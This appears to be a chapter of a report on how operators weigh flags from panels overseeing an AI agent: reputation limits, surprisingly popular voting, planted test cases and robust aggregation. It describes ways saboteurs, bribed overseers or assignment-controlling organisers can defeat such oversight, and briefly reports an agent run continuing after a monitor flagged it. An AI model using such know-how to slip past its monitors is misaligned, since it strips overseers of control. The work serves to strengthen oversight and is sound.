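When nobody can check a flag in time, an operator can still consider who raised it. An overseer whose earlier warnings proved correct seems to deserve more weight than one whose warnings did not. The operator can also ask overseers what they expect their colleagues to report. If a flag is more common than they expected, it may deserve more weight than its share of the votes alone would give it.

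### Earning influence by being right

A reputation based on agreement falls when an overseer dissents, even if the dissent is correct. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the Influence Limiter, which compares reports with the truth instead of with each other. It was designed for recommender systems, which suggest films, articles or products based on other people's ratings. Such systems attract fake accounts and paid ratings. On the article site Digg, for example, people paid to have their articles rated highly.

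The method works in three steps:

1. The system makes one prediction before it counts a rater's report and another afterwards.
2. Once the true answer is known, the system compares the errors of the two predictions. If the report reduced the error, the rater gains that much credit. If it increased the error, the rater loses that much.
3. On the next item, the system scales down the rater's influence so that the most damage the new report could do is no more than the rater's credit plus a small starting allowance.

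The operator chooses *n*, the number of identities an attacker might control, and *c*, the total damage the operator will accept from them. Each rater has an allowance of *c*/*n* and can't do more net damage than that, so *n* identities together can't do more than *c*. This limit covers only the immediate effect of each report, not how a false report affects the system's use of later ones.

An overseer who approves everything gets no credit, because this leaves a low prediction unchanged. Repeating a flag that has already moved the prediction also brings little or no credit. An overseer has to correct an error that the panel would otherwise have made to gain credit.

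Suppose the operator of a panel fears that four overseers are compromised and will accept 0.4 points of damage from them in total, so each overseer starts with an allowance of 0.1. The ninth overseer keeps recognising harms that her colleagues miss. Each time, their reports give a score of 0 when the true harm is 10. Her first warning can raise the score only to 0.1, because that would add 0.1 to the error if she were wrong. She is right, so the error falls by 0.1 and her limit doubles to 0.2. Her limit doubles again after every correct warning until it reaches the top of the scale.

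| Correct warnings before this one | Panel's score after her report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 10 |

If the pause line is 5, her seventh warning is the first to stop the agent. The first six harmful actions go ahead unless some other safeguard stops them.

### What the limits cost honest overseers

By the time the ninth overseer has full influence, the limits have added 57.3 points of error that her reports would otherwise have removed. Halving the allowance would add one more warning to the table and almost 10 more points of error. The loss therefore grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. Resnick and Sami proved that this holds in general. The information that the Influence Limiter discards from an honest rater, totalled over everything that person ever rates, is at most

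O(log(n/c))

where O again hides a constant factor.

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, showed that no method with the same protection can do much better. In the worst case, any such method must discard Ω(log(n/c)) from each genuine rater, which is the same amount up to a constant factor. IGERT's *Game theory to analyze online recommender systems*, a short summary of the research, gives the figure as about log *n*, which is equivalent when *c* is fixed.

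The proof of the lower bound uses attackers who guess at random. Suppose 100 of them answer questions on which a guess has an even chance of being right. After five questions, about three of them will have answered every one correctly, and a method that gives full influence after five correct answers would give it to these three, because their records are indistinguishable from an expert's. To keep the expected number of lucky guessers among *n* attackers below *c*, the method must wait for about log₂(*n*/*c*) answers before giving anyone full influence, including the experts.

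To withstand an unlimited number of fake raters, a system would have to discard everything the genuine raters reported, which would make it useless. The operator of a harm panel appoints the overseers, which limits an attacker to at most nine identities on a panel of nine.

The loss doesn't keep growing with the number of actions an overseer reviews, but most of it comes at the beginning. The method discounts a newcomer's first true warning more than any later one. If the ninth overseer has just transferred from the clinic, she may be the only person who knows what its staff still use, but her report can move the score by only a tenth of a point.

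Few overseers are right every time. In the example, an overseer who uses her whole limit and is wrong loses all of it and can never regain influence. An overseer whose flags are correct 80% of the time does best by using about 60% of her limit each time. She would then typically need about 23 flags before she could stop an action alone.

Many useful overseers do worse than that. In the earlier example, an honest overseer's lone flag had only a 29% chance of being right but still justified a pause, because a missed harm was 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If every error counts equally, flags like this that move the score all the way to 10 add more error than they remove on average, so the overseer loses influence.

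The operator can avoid this by measuring damage in false alarms, so that a mistaken flag counts as a loss of 1 and a correct one as a gain of 100. If each overseer starts with an allowance of ten, even a newcomer's first flag can pause the agent, because it can do at most 1 unit of damage. The chance that this overseer's first ten flags are all mistaken, which would use up her allowance, is about 3%. However, four saboteurs can together cause 40 needless pauses.

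A limit on total damage still allows serious damage in a single case. With these losses, a saboteur who raises one true warning earns enough credit for 100 false alarms. If overseers can also use credit to cancel a colleague's flag, the same warning earns the saboteur enough to let one harmful action through. It seems safer to let overseers use credit earned from flagging only to raise further flags.

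### A guarantee for every honest group

The Influence Limiter needs many reports from the same rater. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) considered communities in which any two members may deal with each other only once or never. In one version, a user in each of *T* rounds can choose to deal with a resource, such as a restaurant or a merchant. The payoff is between −ρ and ρ if the user accepts and zero otherwise. The protocol initially allows every interaction, then adjusts how far each user should trust each resource as results come in.

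Let *N* be the number of users and resources together. Choose any group of honest users, along with the resources that suit them. Their expected total payoff is at least what they would have earned by using those resources and no others, minus

O(ρ × ∛(N × T²))

The guarantee holds for every such group at once, so the protocol doesn't need to know who is honest, and groups with incompatible tastes can coexist. According to *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), the published version, the system works even if a large majority of users are malicious. Christiano also proved that every protocol has cases in which the honest group loses on the order of ρ√(NT).

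Suppose nine offices use the same AI agent, and each decides for itself whether to allow eleven clean-up tools. The tools work well at six offices but delete patient records at the other three. An average over all nine offices would make the tools look good. The guarantee covers the three offices as a group, so the good results at the other six can't mislead them indefinitely.

It may still mislead them for a long time, though. If the hidden constant is 1, the permitted loss after 2,000 decisions is about 431ρ. The three offices make a third of those decisions, so they can earn at most 667ρ. After 20,000 decisions, the permitted loss is 2,000ρ and the most they can earn is 6,667ρ. A small group with unusual needs therefore gets little protection at first, much like a newcomer under the Influence Limiter.

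A panel that makes one decision for everybody can't use the guarantee in this form. One office can refuse a tool while another accepts it, but the clinic's database is either deleted or kept for everyone. Severe harms also weaken the bound, because ρ has to be as large as the worst possible loss. If deleting patient records is 100 times as bad as a successful clean-up is good, the permitted loss in the example rises to the value of 43,100 successful clean-ups. Users also learn a payoff only from interactions that go ahead, so someone has to use a dangerous tool before the protocol can identify it as dangerous.

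### Why rare harms leave short records

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 actions, ten of which are harmful, and flags eight of the ten. The usual 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from 44% to 97%, so she might be anything from a poor judge to an excellent one. The same record gives a much better estimate of her false-alarm rate. If she flagged 20 of the 990 harmless actions, that rate is probably between 1% and 3%.

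The operator would have to review about 6,000 actions, enough to yield about 60 confirmed harms, to estimate her detection rate to within ten percentage points. A separate record for each kind of harm would be more relevant, since an overseer who understands clinics may know nothing about chemistry. But it would divide the ten cases into smaller groups, and the ninth overseer's record might contain one deletion of clinic data or none.

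Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it depends almost entirely on the harmless actions. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, give each annotator a separate ability for each class of item. An annotator may be good at recognising both classes, neither, only the common one or only the rare one. Their model also allows some items to be harder than others, which Dawid and Skene's does not. If the true class of an item is *k*, the probability that an annotator labels it correctly is

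1 / (1 + e^−(α − β))

where α is the annotator's ability on class *k* and β is the difficulty of the item. An algorithm estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the true labels together from the annotators' labels alone.

Singer and colleagues also worked out when a majority vote can be trusted to find the rare class. If specialists recognise at least 90% of rare items and everyone else recognises almost none, more than 56% of the members must be specialists, even on a very large panel, whereas one in nine members of the clinic panel is a specialist.

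On 16 sets of real two-class labels, the model found 85.9% of the rare items on average, compared with 73.2% for a majority vote and 81.1% for Dawid–Skene. PLAT, an earlier method designed for unbalanced classes, also found 85.9%. When majority voting and Dawid–Skene had access to some true answers and the new model had none, the new model's lead over both grew as the rare class became rarer. Singer and colleagues attribute this to how the model handles difficulty. Another reason may be that a random sample of true answers contains few from the rare class.

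Part of the gain resembles what an operator would get by requiring fewer flags. On one set of product labels, in which about one item in eight was rare, the model found 82.5% of the rare items and Dawid–Skene found 64.0%. The published accuracy scores imply that the model also mislabelled about 18% of the common items, compared with about 2% for Dawid–Skene. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a harm panel, but the operator should compare it with lowering *k*.

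On the most unbalanced set, which had 19 common items for every rare one, the model found 80% of the rare items, the same as a majority vote. Every method's result on that set is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that it contains only five rare items. If so, one more success or failure would have changed the result by 20 points.

A model that uses only labels also cannot determine whether the ninth overseer is a specialist or is prone to false alarms. Her record can help decide which she is only after someone has checked some of her flags.

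### Answers that are more popular than expected

An overseer's record can't help with a question unlike any they have faced. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person what they think the answer is and what share of the others will give each answer. The operator then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted.

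Their example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Only 60% do, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and it is the correct answer.

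Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with identical votes and levels of confidence but opposite right answers. They proved that votes and confidence alone cannot determine the right answer, even with unlimited respondents who reason perfectly. The predictions supply the missing information because they show how people would have voted if the other answer had been true.

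The proof that the surprisingly popular answer is correct requires several conditions:

- There are two possible answers, and not everyone gives the right one.
- Everybody knows how likely each answer was beforehand and how votes would split in each case, and uses Bayes' rule to make predictions.
- Given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of the others' and comes from the same distribution.
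- The number of respondents is infinite.

A more complicated version handles questions with several answers. The method can still work when people's reasoning is slightly imperfect. For example, if people who find the prediction too difficult all write 50%, the outcome moves closer to a majority vote.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, with reductions of 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. On the 290 questions for which respondents also gave their confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

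The art study is the closest to a harm panel, because experts expect expensive works to be rare, just as overseers expect harmful actions to be rare. Each expert reasonably guesses low when in doubt, but a majority vote counts this shared expectation once for every expert. A typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, while a majority vote of the professionals had a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular rule reduced the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

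Whether the rule lowers or raises the threshold depends on what people predict. Suppose those who don't flag an item predict on average that a share *a* of the panel will flag it, and those who do flag it predict a share *b*. The flags win if their actual share is more than

a / (1 + a − b)

For the art professionals, *a* was 14% and *b* was 53%, which gives a threshold of 23%. In the skin lesion study, doctors who thought a lesion benign predicted that 34% would call it malignant, and those who thought it malignant predicted 79%. With those averages, "malignant" would need 62% of the votes, more than a majority rule requires. The prediction-based rule still agreed with the biopsies better than the other methods did. An operator should count missed harms separately before adopting it, because it could make fewer errors overall without missing fewer harms.

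### Predictions on a panel of nine

Suppose the nine overseers vote on the database deletion and also predict what share of the panel will flag it. Only the ninth overseer flags it, so the actual share is 1/9, or 11.1%. She predicts 11% because she knows that her colleagues have seen only the notes.

If each of the other eight predicts 5%, the average prediction is (8 × 5 + 11)/9, or 5.7%. The flag is more common than predicted, so "harmful" wins and the agent pauses. If the other eight each predict 15%, the average is 14.6%, and "harmful" loses because the flag is less common than predicted.

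A saboteur who falsely flagged the action and predicted 11% would get the same result in both cases. The result depends on how many flags the colleagues expected, and they expect more when the action looks dangerous in the notes, so a lone flag wins only if the action looks safe. In a small panel, the rule therefore gives a lone flag almost no protection of its own. It amounts to a *k*-of-*n* rule in which the overseers' predictions set *k*.

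That is a serious weakness when harms are rare. Suppose, as before, that one action in a hundred is harmful, that overseers accidentally flag 2% of the actions they cannot judge, and that one overseer in nine can recognise the harm and flags it 80% of the time. On average, overseers then flag 10.7% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. An overseer who knew these figures would expect about 2.1% of colleagues to flag a typical action, because it is almost certainly harmless. One flag from nine overseers is about 11%, which exceeds that prediction, so the rule stops every action that gets a flag, including 16.6% of harmless actions.

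A larger panel helps only if it is very large. With 900 overseers, a harmless action gets 18 accidental flags on average and 19 are enough for the flags to win, so the panel would stop about 44% of harmless actions. Bringing this down to 1% would take roughly 140,000 ideal overseers, because the prediction is so close to the normal rate of accidental flags. With the same 900 overseers, a fixed threshold of 50 flags would separate harmful from harmless actions almost perfectly. An operator who knows how often overseers flag each kind of action should use that knowledge to choose *k* directly.

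Prelec and colleagues' simulations gave better results for small groups, but the two answers in them were often about equally likely beforehand. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majority votes 86%, while the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right in large groups and good but imperfect in small ones. But in simulated studies with 30 people and 50 questions, the rule's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

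### Dishonest predictions

Asking for predictions gives a dishonest overseer a second way to influence the result. If a saboteur raises the only flag and the eight colleagues each predict 12%, a prediction of 11% from the saboteur makes the average 11.9%, so the flag loses. A prediction of 0% lowers the average to 10.7%, so the flag wins.

The opposite attack is more powerful. Suppose seven colleagues predict 5%, the ninth overseer truthfully flags the deletion and predicts 11%, and one bribed colleague stays silent but predicts that everybody will flag it. That one false prediction raises the average to 16.2%, so the flag loses without anyone having to vote against it.

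The operator could prevent that attack by comparing the actual share with the median prediction, which is still 5%. This does nothing about false flags, but in the ideal case the logic of the proof still holds, because nobody who reasons correctly predicts more votes for the right answer than it actually gets.

Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for honesty with the Bayesian truth serum. It rewards accurate predictions of others' answers, and it scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Under the theory's assumptions, honest answers maximise the expected reward. But an overseer who has taken a large bribe has little reason to care about a small bonus.

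### Rankings and panels of AI models

Later studies extended the rule to more complicated answers. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) asked 720 online workers to rank sets of four countries, films or paintings. Predicting how often others would choose each of the 24 possible rankings would have been too much work, so the workers predicted only the most common first choice or ranking, or the order of popularity. Combining votes with these simpler predictions recovered the true rankings better than conventional voting rules did.

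Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, found a similar advantage with 432 participants and 36 items, although each participant saw only five items at a time. An operator might use such a method to decide which flagged actions reviewers should examine first. However, the two studies collected 20 and 16 responses to each question in each format, about twice as many as a panel of nine could supply.

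The surprisingly popular rule did not help panels of AI models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the models' past answers to estimate what each model's answer implied about the others'. They proved that, in their setting, the right answer's expected lead is at least as large under a majority vote as under this rule. An inverse version of the rule that they designed did better than majority voting in their experiments.

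Ai and colleagues explain the result by arguing that capable models have less of the shared bias that the rule corrects in people. Their procedure may also contribute, because they shuffle the answer labels so that every label is equally likely to be right. That removes any shared expectation that one answer is rare. AI judges that screen for rare harms would have such an expectation, so the proof doesn't settle whether predictions would help them.

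### What a prediction can tell a reviewer

Individual predictions may be more useful to reviewers than the rule. In the Philadelphia study, people who correctly answered "no" expected most others to disagree, while those who answered "yes" expected others to agree. An overseer who flags the deletion and predicts that nobody else will implies that she knows something her colleagues don't. If she expects most of them to flag it too, she probably thinks the harm is visible in the notes, and their silence is stronger evidence that she has made a mistake.

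A saboteur can also predict being alone, so the reviewers still have to ask what the flagger knows and check the answer.

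## Testing the rule with planted cases

Most of the error rates in the examples so far were assumptions, such as an overseer flagging 80% of the harms she can see. An operator can measure these rates instead by planting cases with known answers.

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose testing people who review AI agents' work in the same way, using planted flaws such as a backdoor in a code change. They know of no published test of this kind.

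### Two kinds of planted case

In one kind of planted case, the operator chooses a harmful action, such as deleting a database that a clinic still uses, and puts the decisive fact where only one of the nine overseers will find it. The other eight get the usual notes.

The other kind of planted case is a false flag, in which the operator picks a harmless action and tells one overseer to get it stopped by any means a bribed colleague might use, including inventing a clinic. In both kinds, the software must block the action whatever the panel decides.

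Since identical reports alone can't separate the two cases, any gap between their results measures what the reviews, checks and past records add.

The operator also needs a control in which all nine overseers see the decisive fact. Without it, the operator might blame the panel for errors caused by the difficulty of the task. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) includes this control in 65 decision tasks for AI agents. Groups were right 30.1% of the time when each agent held only some of the facts, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, groups of people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, but people with all the facts were right only 60.4% of the time.

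Planted reports should not count towards anyone's record. Otherwise an overseer who lied on instruction would lose influence for it.

### What to measure

The operator should record how often the informed overseer flags the planted harm, how often her flag stops the action (the survival rate), and how often a false flag stops an action. The operator should also count the reviewers' time and the delay involved in each outcome. Speed matters too, because a flag upheld after the agent has acted comes too late to prevent the harm. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

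Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, recommend counting two kinds of changed decision separately. A rescue turns a wrong majority decision into a right one, and a regression does the reverse. With *R* rescues and *D* regressions in *N* cases, accuracy changes by

(R − D) / N

Letting computer programs overrule AI models' majority votes on mathematics problems raised accuracy by similar amounts under two settings, 2.15 and 2.59 percentage points. The first setting introduced 0.67 new errors per 100 cases, and the second introduced none.

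The table shows invented results for 40 planted cases of each kind. The last two columns give the estimated loss from 100 lone flags in live operation, counting a wrongly cancelled action as 1, a missed harm as 100 and a review as 0.2.

| Rule | True lone flags that stopped the action | False lone flags that stopped the action | Cost if 1 flag in 100 is true | Cost if 5 flags in 100 are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
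| Majority vote | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 100 | 500 |
| Cancel after any flag | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 99 | 95 |
| Review by people with the same notes | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 115 | 434 |
| Review by someone with access | 32 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 50 | 130 |

The two middle columns show whether a rule distinguishes true flags from false ones. Only review by someone with access clearly does. Reviewers who read the same notes uphold nearly as many false flags as true ones, and if true flags are rare, their review does more harm than good.

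The cost columns show which rule to choose. Review by someone with access makes the fewest errors in the test, but the reviewers still dismiss a fifth of the real harms, so cancelling after any flag has a lower cost once more than about 3% of lone flags are true. Half the planted flags are true, and the share in live operation is probably very different, so the operator has to reweight the results before comparing rules.

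### How many cases to plant

Suppose true lone flags survive 50% of the time under one rule and 80% under another. The usual formula for the number of planted harms per rule is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.8 − 0.5)²

Here 0.65 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is about 39 per group. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from a research unit in Cambridge, gives 40. For a 90% chance of detection, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 90 power* gives 54.

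Comparing two rules therefore takes 80 planted harms, or 160 cases if the operator also plants as many false flags. Checking a single rule against a fixed standard takes fewer. If the operator plants 20 harms and accepts the rule when at least 15 of the flags survive, a rule with an 80% survival rate passes about 80% of the time, and one with a 50% rate about 2%.

If 3% of the actions are planted cases, a panel that reviews 1,000 actions a day reviews 160 planted cases in under a week. A panel that reviews 20 actions a week would need five years, so it should run the test as a batch before adopting the rule.

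Judging individual overseers takes many more cases. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, the minimum for a rough first indication of who performs better. By the last half-year, the number needed had risen to 189, probably because most screeners were catching nearly everything. An operator should replace planted cases that almost everyone gets right.

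Screeners who did better on planted images also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. But screeners caught planted images more often than real items, and some of the images looked artificial. Planted cases are therefore more reliable for comparing rules than for predicting how many real harms a panel will stop.

### When one vote can change a majority

The survival rate under a plain majority vote can be calculated without a test. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, proves that on a panel with an odd number of members, replacing one vote can change the decision only if the margin was a single vote. On a panel of nine, the margin is a single vote only when four or five members flag the action, so a lone flag's survival rate is zero. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, an overseer's flag changes the outcome only when exactly *k* − 1 colleagues have flagged the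 action.

Shu tested how much a better source of evidence improves accuracy. Seven AI judges voted on whether each of 3,241 computer programs was correct, and Shu replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on programs with a 4–3 vote, which made up 16.2% of the total, and did not change on the rest. In two other set-ups, accuracy on cases decided by one vote rose by 10.4 and 23.3 points.

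By the usual measure of independence, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied to AI judges, the panel was equivalent to 2.61 independent votes before the replacement and 2.57 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. This measure averages the correlation between judges' errors over all cases, including the 84% in which one vote could not matter. An operator who relied on it would have concluded that the test results added nothing. Reporting results separately for each margin is better.

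Of the original panel's 569 errors, 370 occurred at wider margins, where no single replacement could help. The clinic panel's error is of this kind. The test results alone gave 87.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the best version of the panel. This comparison favours the tests, because the full set of the same tests defined which programs counted as correct. Still, an operator with a good check should compare the panel with the check alone.

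### Rules that stop working on small panels

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules on medical data already divided among a few institutions. The heart disease data came from four hospitals, the breast cancer data from six regions and the skin lesion images from six centres. Over 54,214 training runs, each participant and each pair of participants took a turn as the attacker.

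Another 30,130 planned configurations were impossible because they had too few participants for the rule. Bulyan, which trims a set of proposals chosen by Krum, needs at least 4*f* + 3 participants to withstand *f* attackers, compared with Krum's 2*f* + 3.

| Rule | Four participants, one attacker | Six participants, one attacker | Six participants, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Valid | Valid | Valid |
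| Trimmed mean | Same as the median | Valid | Same as the median |
| Krum | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Bulyan | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

With four participants and two attackers, none of the robust rules is valid. A panel of nine can have the same problem when members are away. If the operator assumes two attackers and only five overseers respond, the trimmed mean discards four reports and returns the median, and Krum loses its guarantee. The operator should therefore test the rule with the number of overseers who usually respond.

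Weighting a median can give one participant control even when the others outnumber it. One of six skin centres held 53.4% of the training images, so a median weighted by the number of images returned that centre's update. If the other five had left the project, they would have lost at most 0.7 points of accuracy on their own patients. An overseer with more than half the total weight would likewise decide every case alone.

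### Separating lost information from sabotage

When a large hospital turns malicious, the model loses that hospital's honest data and also receives harmful updates. Malkani separated the two effects by repeating each run without the hospital:

attacked − clean = (hospital absent − clean) + (attacked − hospital absent)

Each term is an accuracy. The first difference on the right is the loss of honest data, and the second is the damage done by the attack.

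| Attacker and rule | Change from losing honest data | Change from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland, 41% of heart patients, median | −19.1 points | +0.3 points |
| Largest skin centre, median | −7.5 points | −3.8 points |
| Largest skin centre, weighted median | −11.4 points | −25.1 points |

In the Cleveland case, the median blocked the attack almost perfectly, but the weighted median failed. Anyone who saw only the total fall of nearly 19 points under the median would have thought that it had failed too.

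An operator can do the same with planted harms by having the informed overseer report honestly in some cases, stay away in others and lie in the rest. Suppose the panel stops 80% of the harms when she is honest, 10% when she is absent and 8% when she lies. Losing her honest report then accounts for 70 of the 72 percentage points lost when she lies, and the lie itself adds only 2. The operator should therefore give a second person access to the clinic's systems instead of choosing a rule that discounts suspicious reports more heavily.

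The operator should also give each overseer a turn as the informed one. Malkani found that the median and similar unweighted rules gave the least influence to participants with unusual updates. This was the smallest hospital in the heart data but the largest centre in the skin data, so an operator could not have told from size alone whose information the rule was discarding.

### Whether anyone asks the informed overseer

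All these tests assume that the informed overseer is on the panel. If an operator saves time by asking only three of the nine overseers, chosen at random, about each action, the informed overseer reviews a third of the actions. Even if 80% of her true flags survive, the operator stops only 27% of the harms that she alone can recognise. Planted cases should enter the queue before the software chooses the panel, because a test that started afterwards, with her already on the panel, would give a figure of 80%.

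Someone who controls the assignments can produce worse results than random assignment would. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who uses people's past judgments to decide who judges what. The judges are all honest, and the organiser cannot change how many items each person judges or how many people judge each item. If Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe, giving each the topic they are stricter about produces more "unsafe" labels.

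In one experiment, 104 people each judged three of 104 chatbot responses. Liu and colleagues chose the assignments to produce as many "unsafe" labels as possible and trained a model on the results. The share of responses this model flagged was 63 percentage points higher than for models trained on assignments that ignored past judgments. On a different split of the same data, the increase was only 5 points. In a study of road videos, the choice of assignments could raise a model's hazard scores by 3.6 points out of 100 or lower them by 3.5.

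The gap between the two pushed models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8 when half of the video assignments were fixed by a public rule that ignored past judgments. Liu and colleagues advise auditors to examine the assignment rules and what the organiser knew, as well as how much each person contributed. On a harm panel, an organiser who wanted deletions approved could give the ninth overseer a full workload of other actions, and the records would then show nine busy overseers and no dissent.

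### Signs of trouble in operation

**Dissent never changes an outcome.** If one in ten lone flags is right, the chance that 30 independent ones are all wrong is about 4%. An operator whose reviewers have dismissed 30 lone flags in a row should have someone else check a sample. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a panel of AI agents in which the radiology agent correctly reported enlarged spaces in the brain and two others called them normal. The coordinating agent noted that imaging expertise was relevant but sided with the other two. An auditor could find the correct report in the log. In another case, all three agents made the same mistake, so the log contained no dissent.

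If weights keep falling for the same few overseers, the operator should check some of their flags against the facts before reducing those weights further. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested common filters for unreliable annotators on two data sets with known spammers. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025) also show that standard models can make good annotators with systematic disagreements look incompetent.

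Fewer lone flags may mean that the agent has become safer or that discouraged overseers have stopped dissenting. Planted harms help distinguish the two explanations, because a discouraged overseer will flag fewer of those too. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models groups in which visible disagreement prompts members to reconsider. Yes-or-no questions are the worst case in that model, because everyone who is wrong supports the same answer.

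Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 data sets and found only two that still had both the individual answers and the known spammers' responses. An operator who stores only the final decision can't replay old cases under a new rule or find out who was right. The log should include every report as submitted, who was asked, what each person could see, the weights used at the time and what eventually happened.
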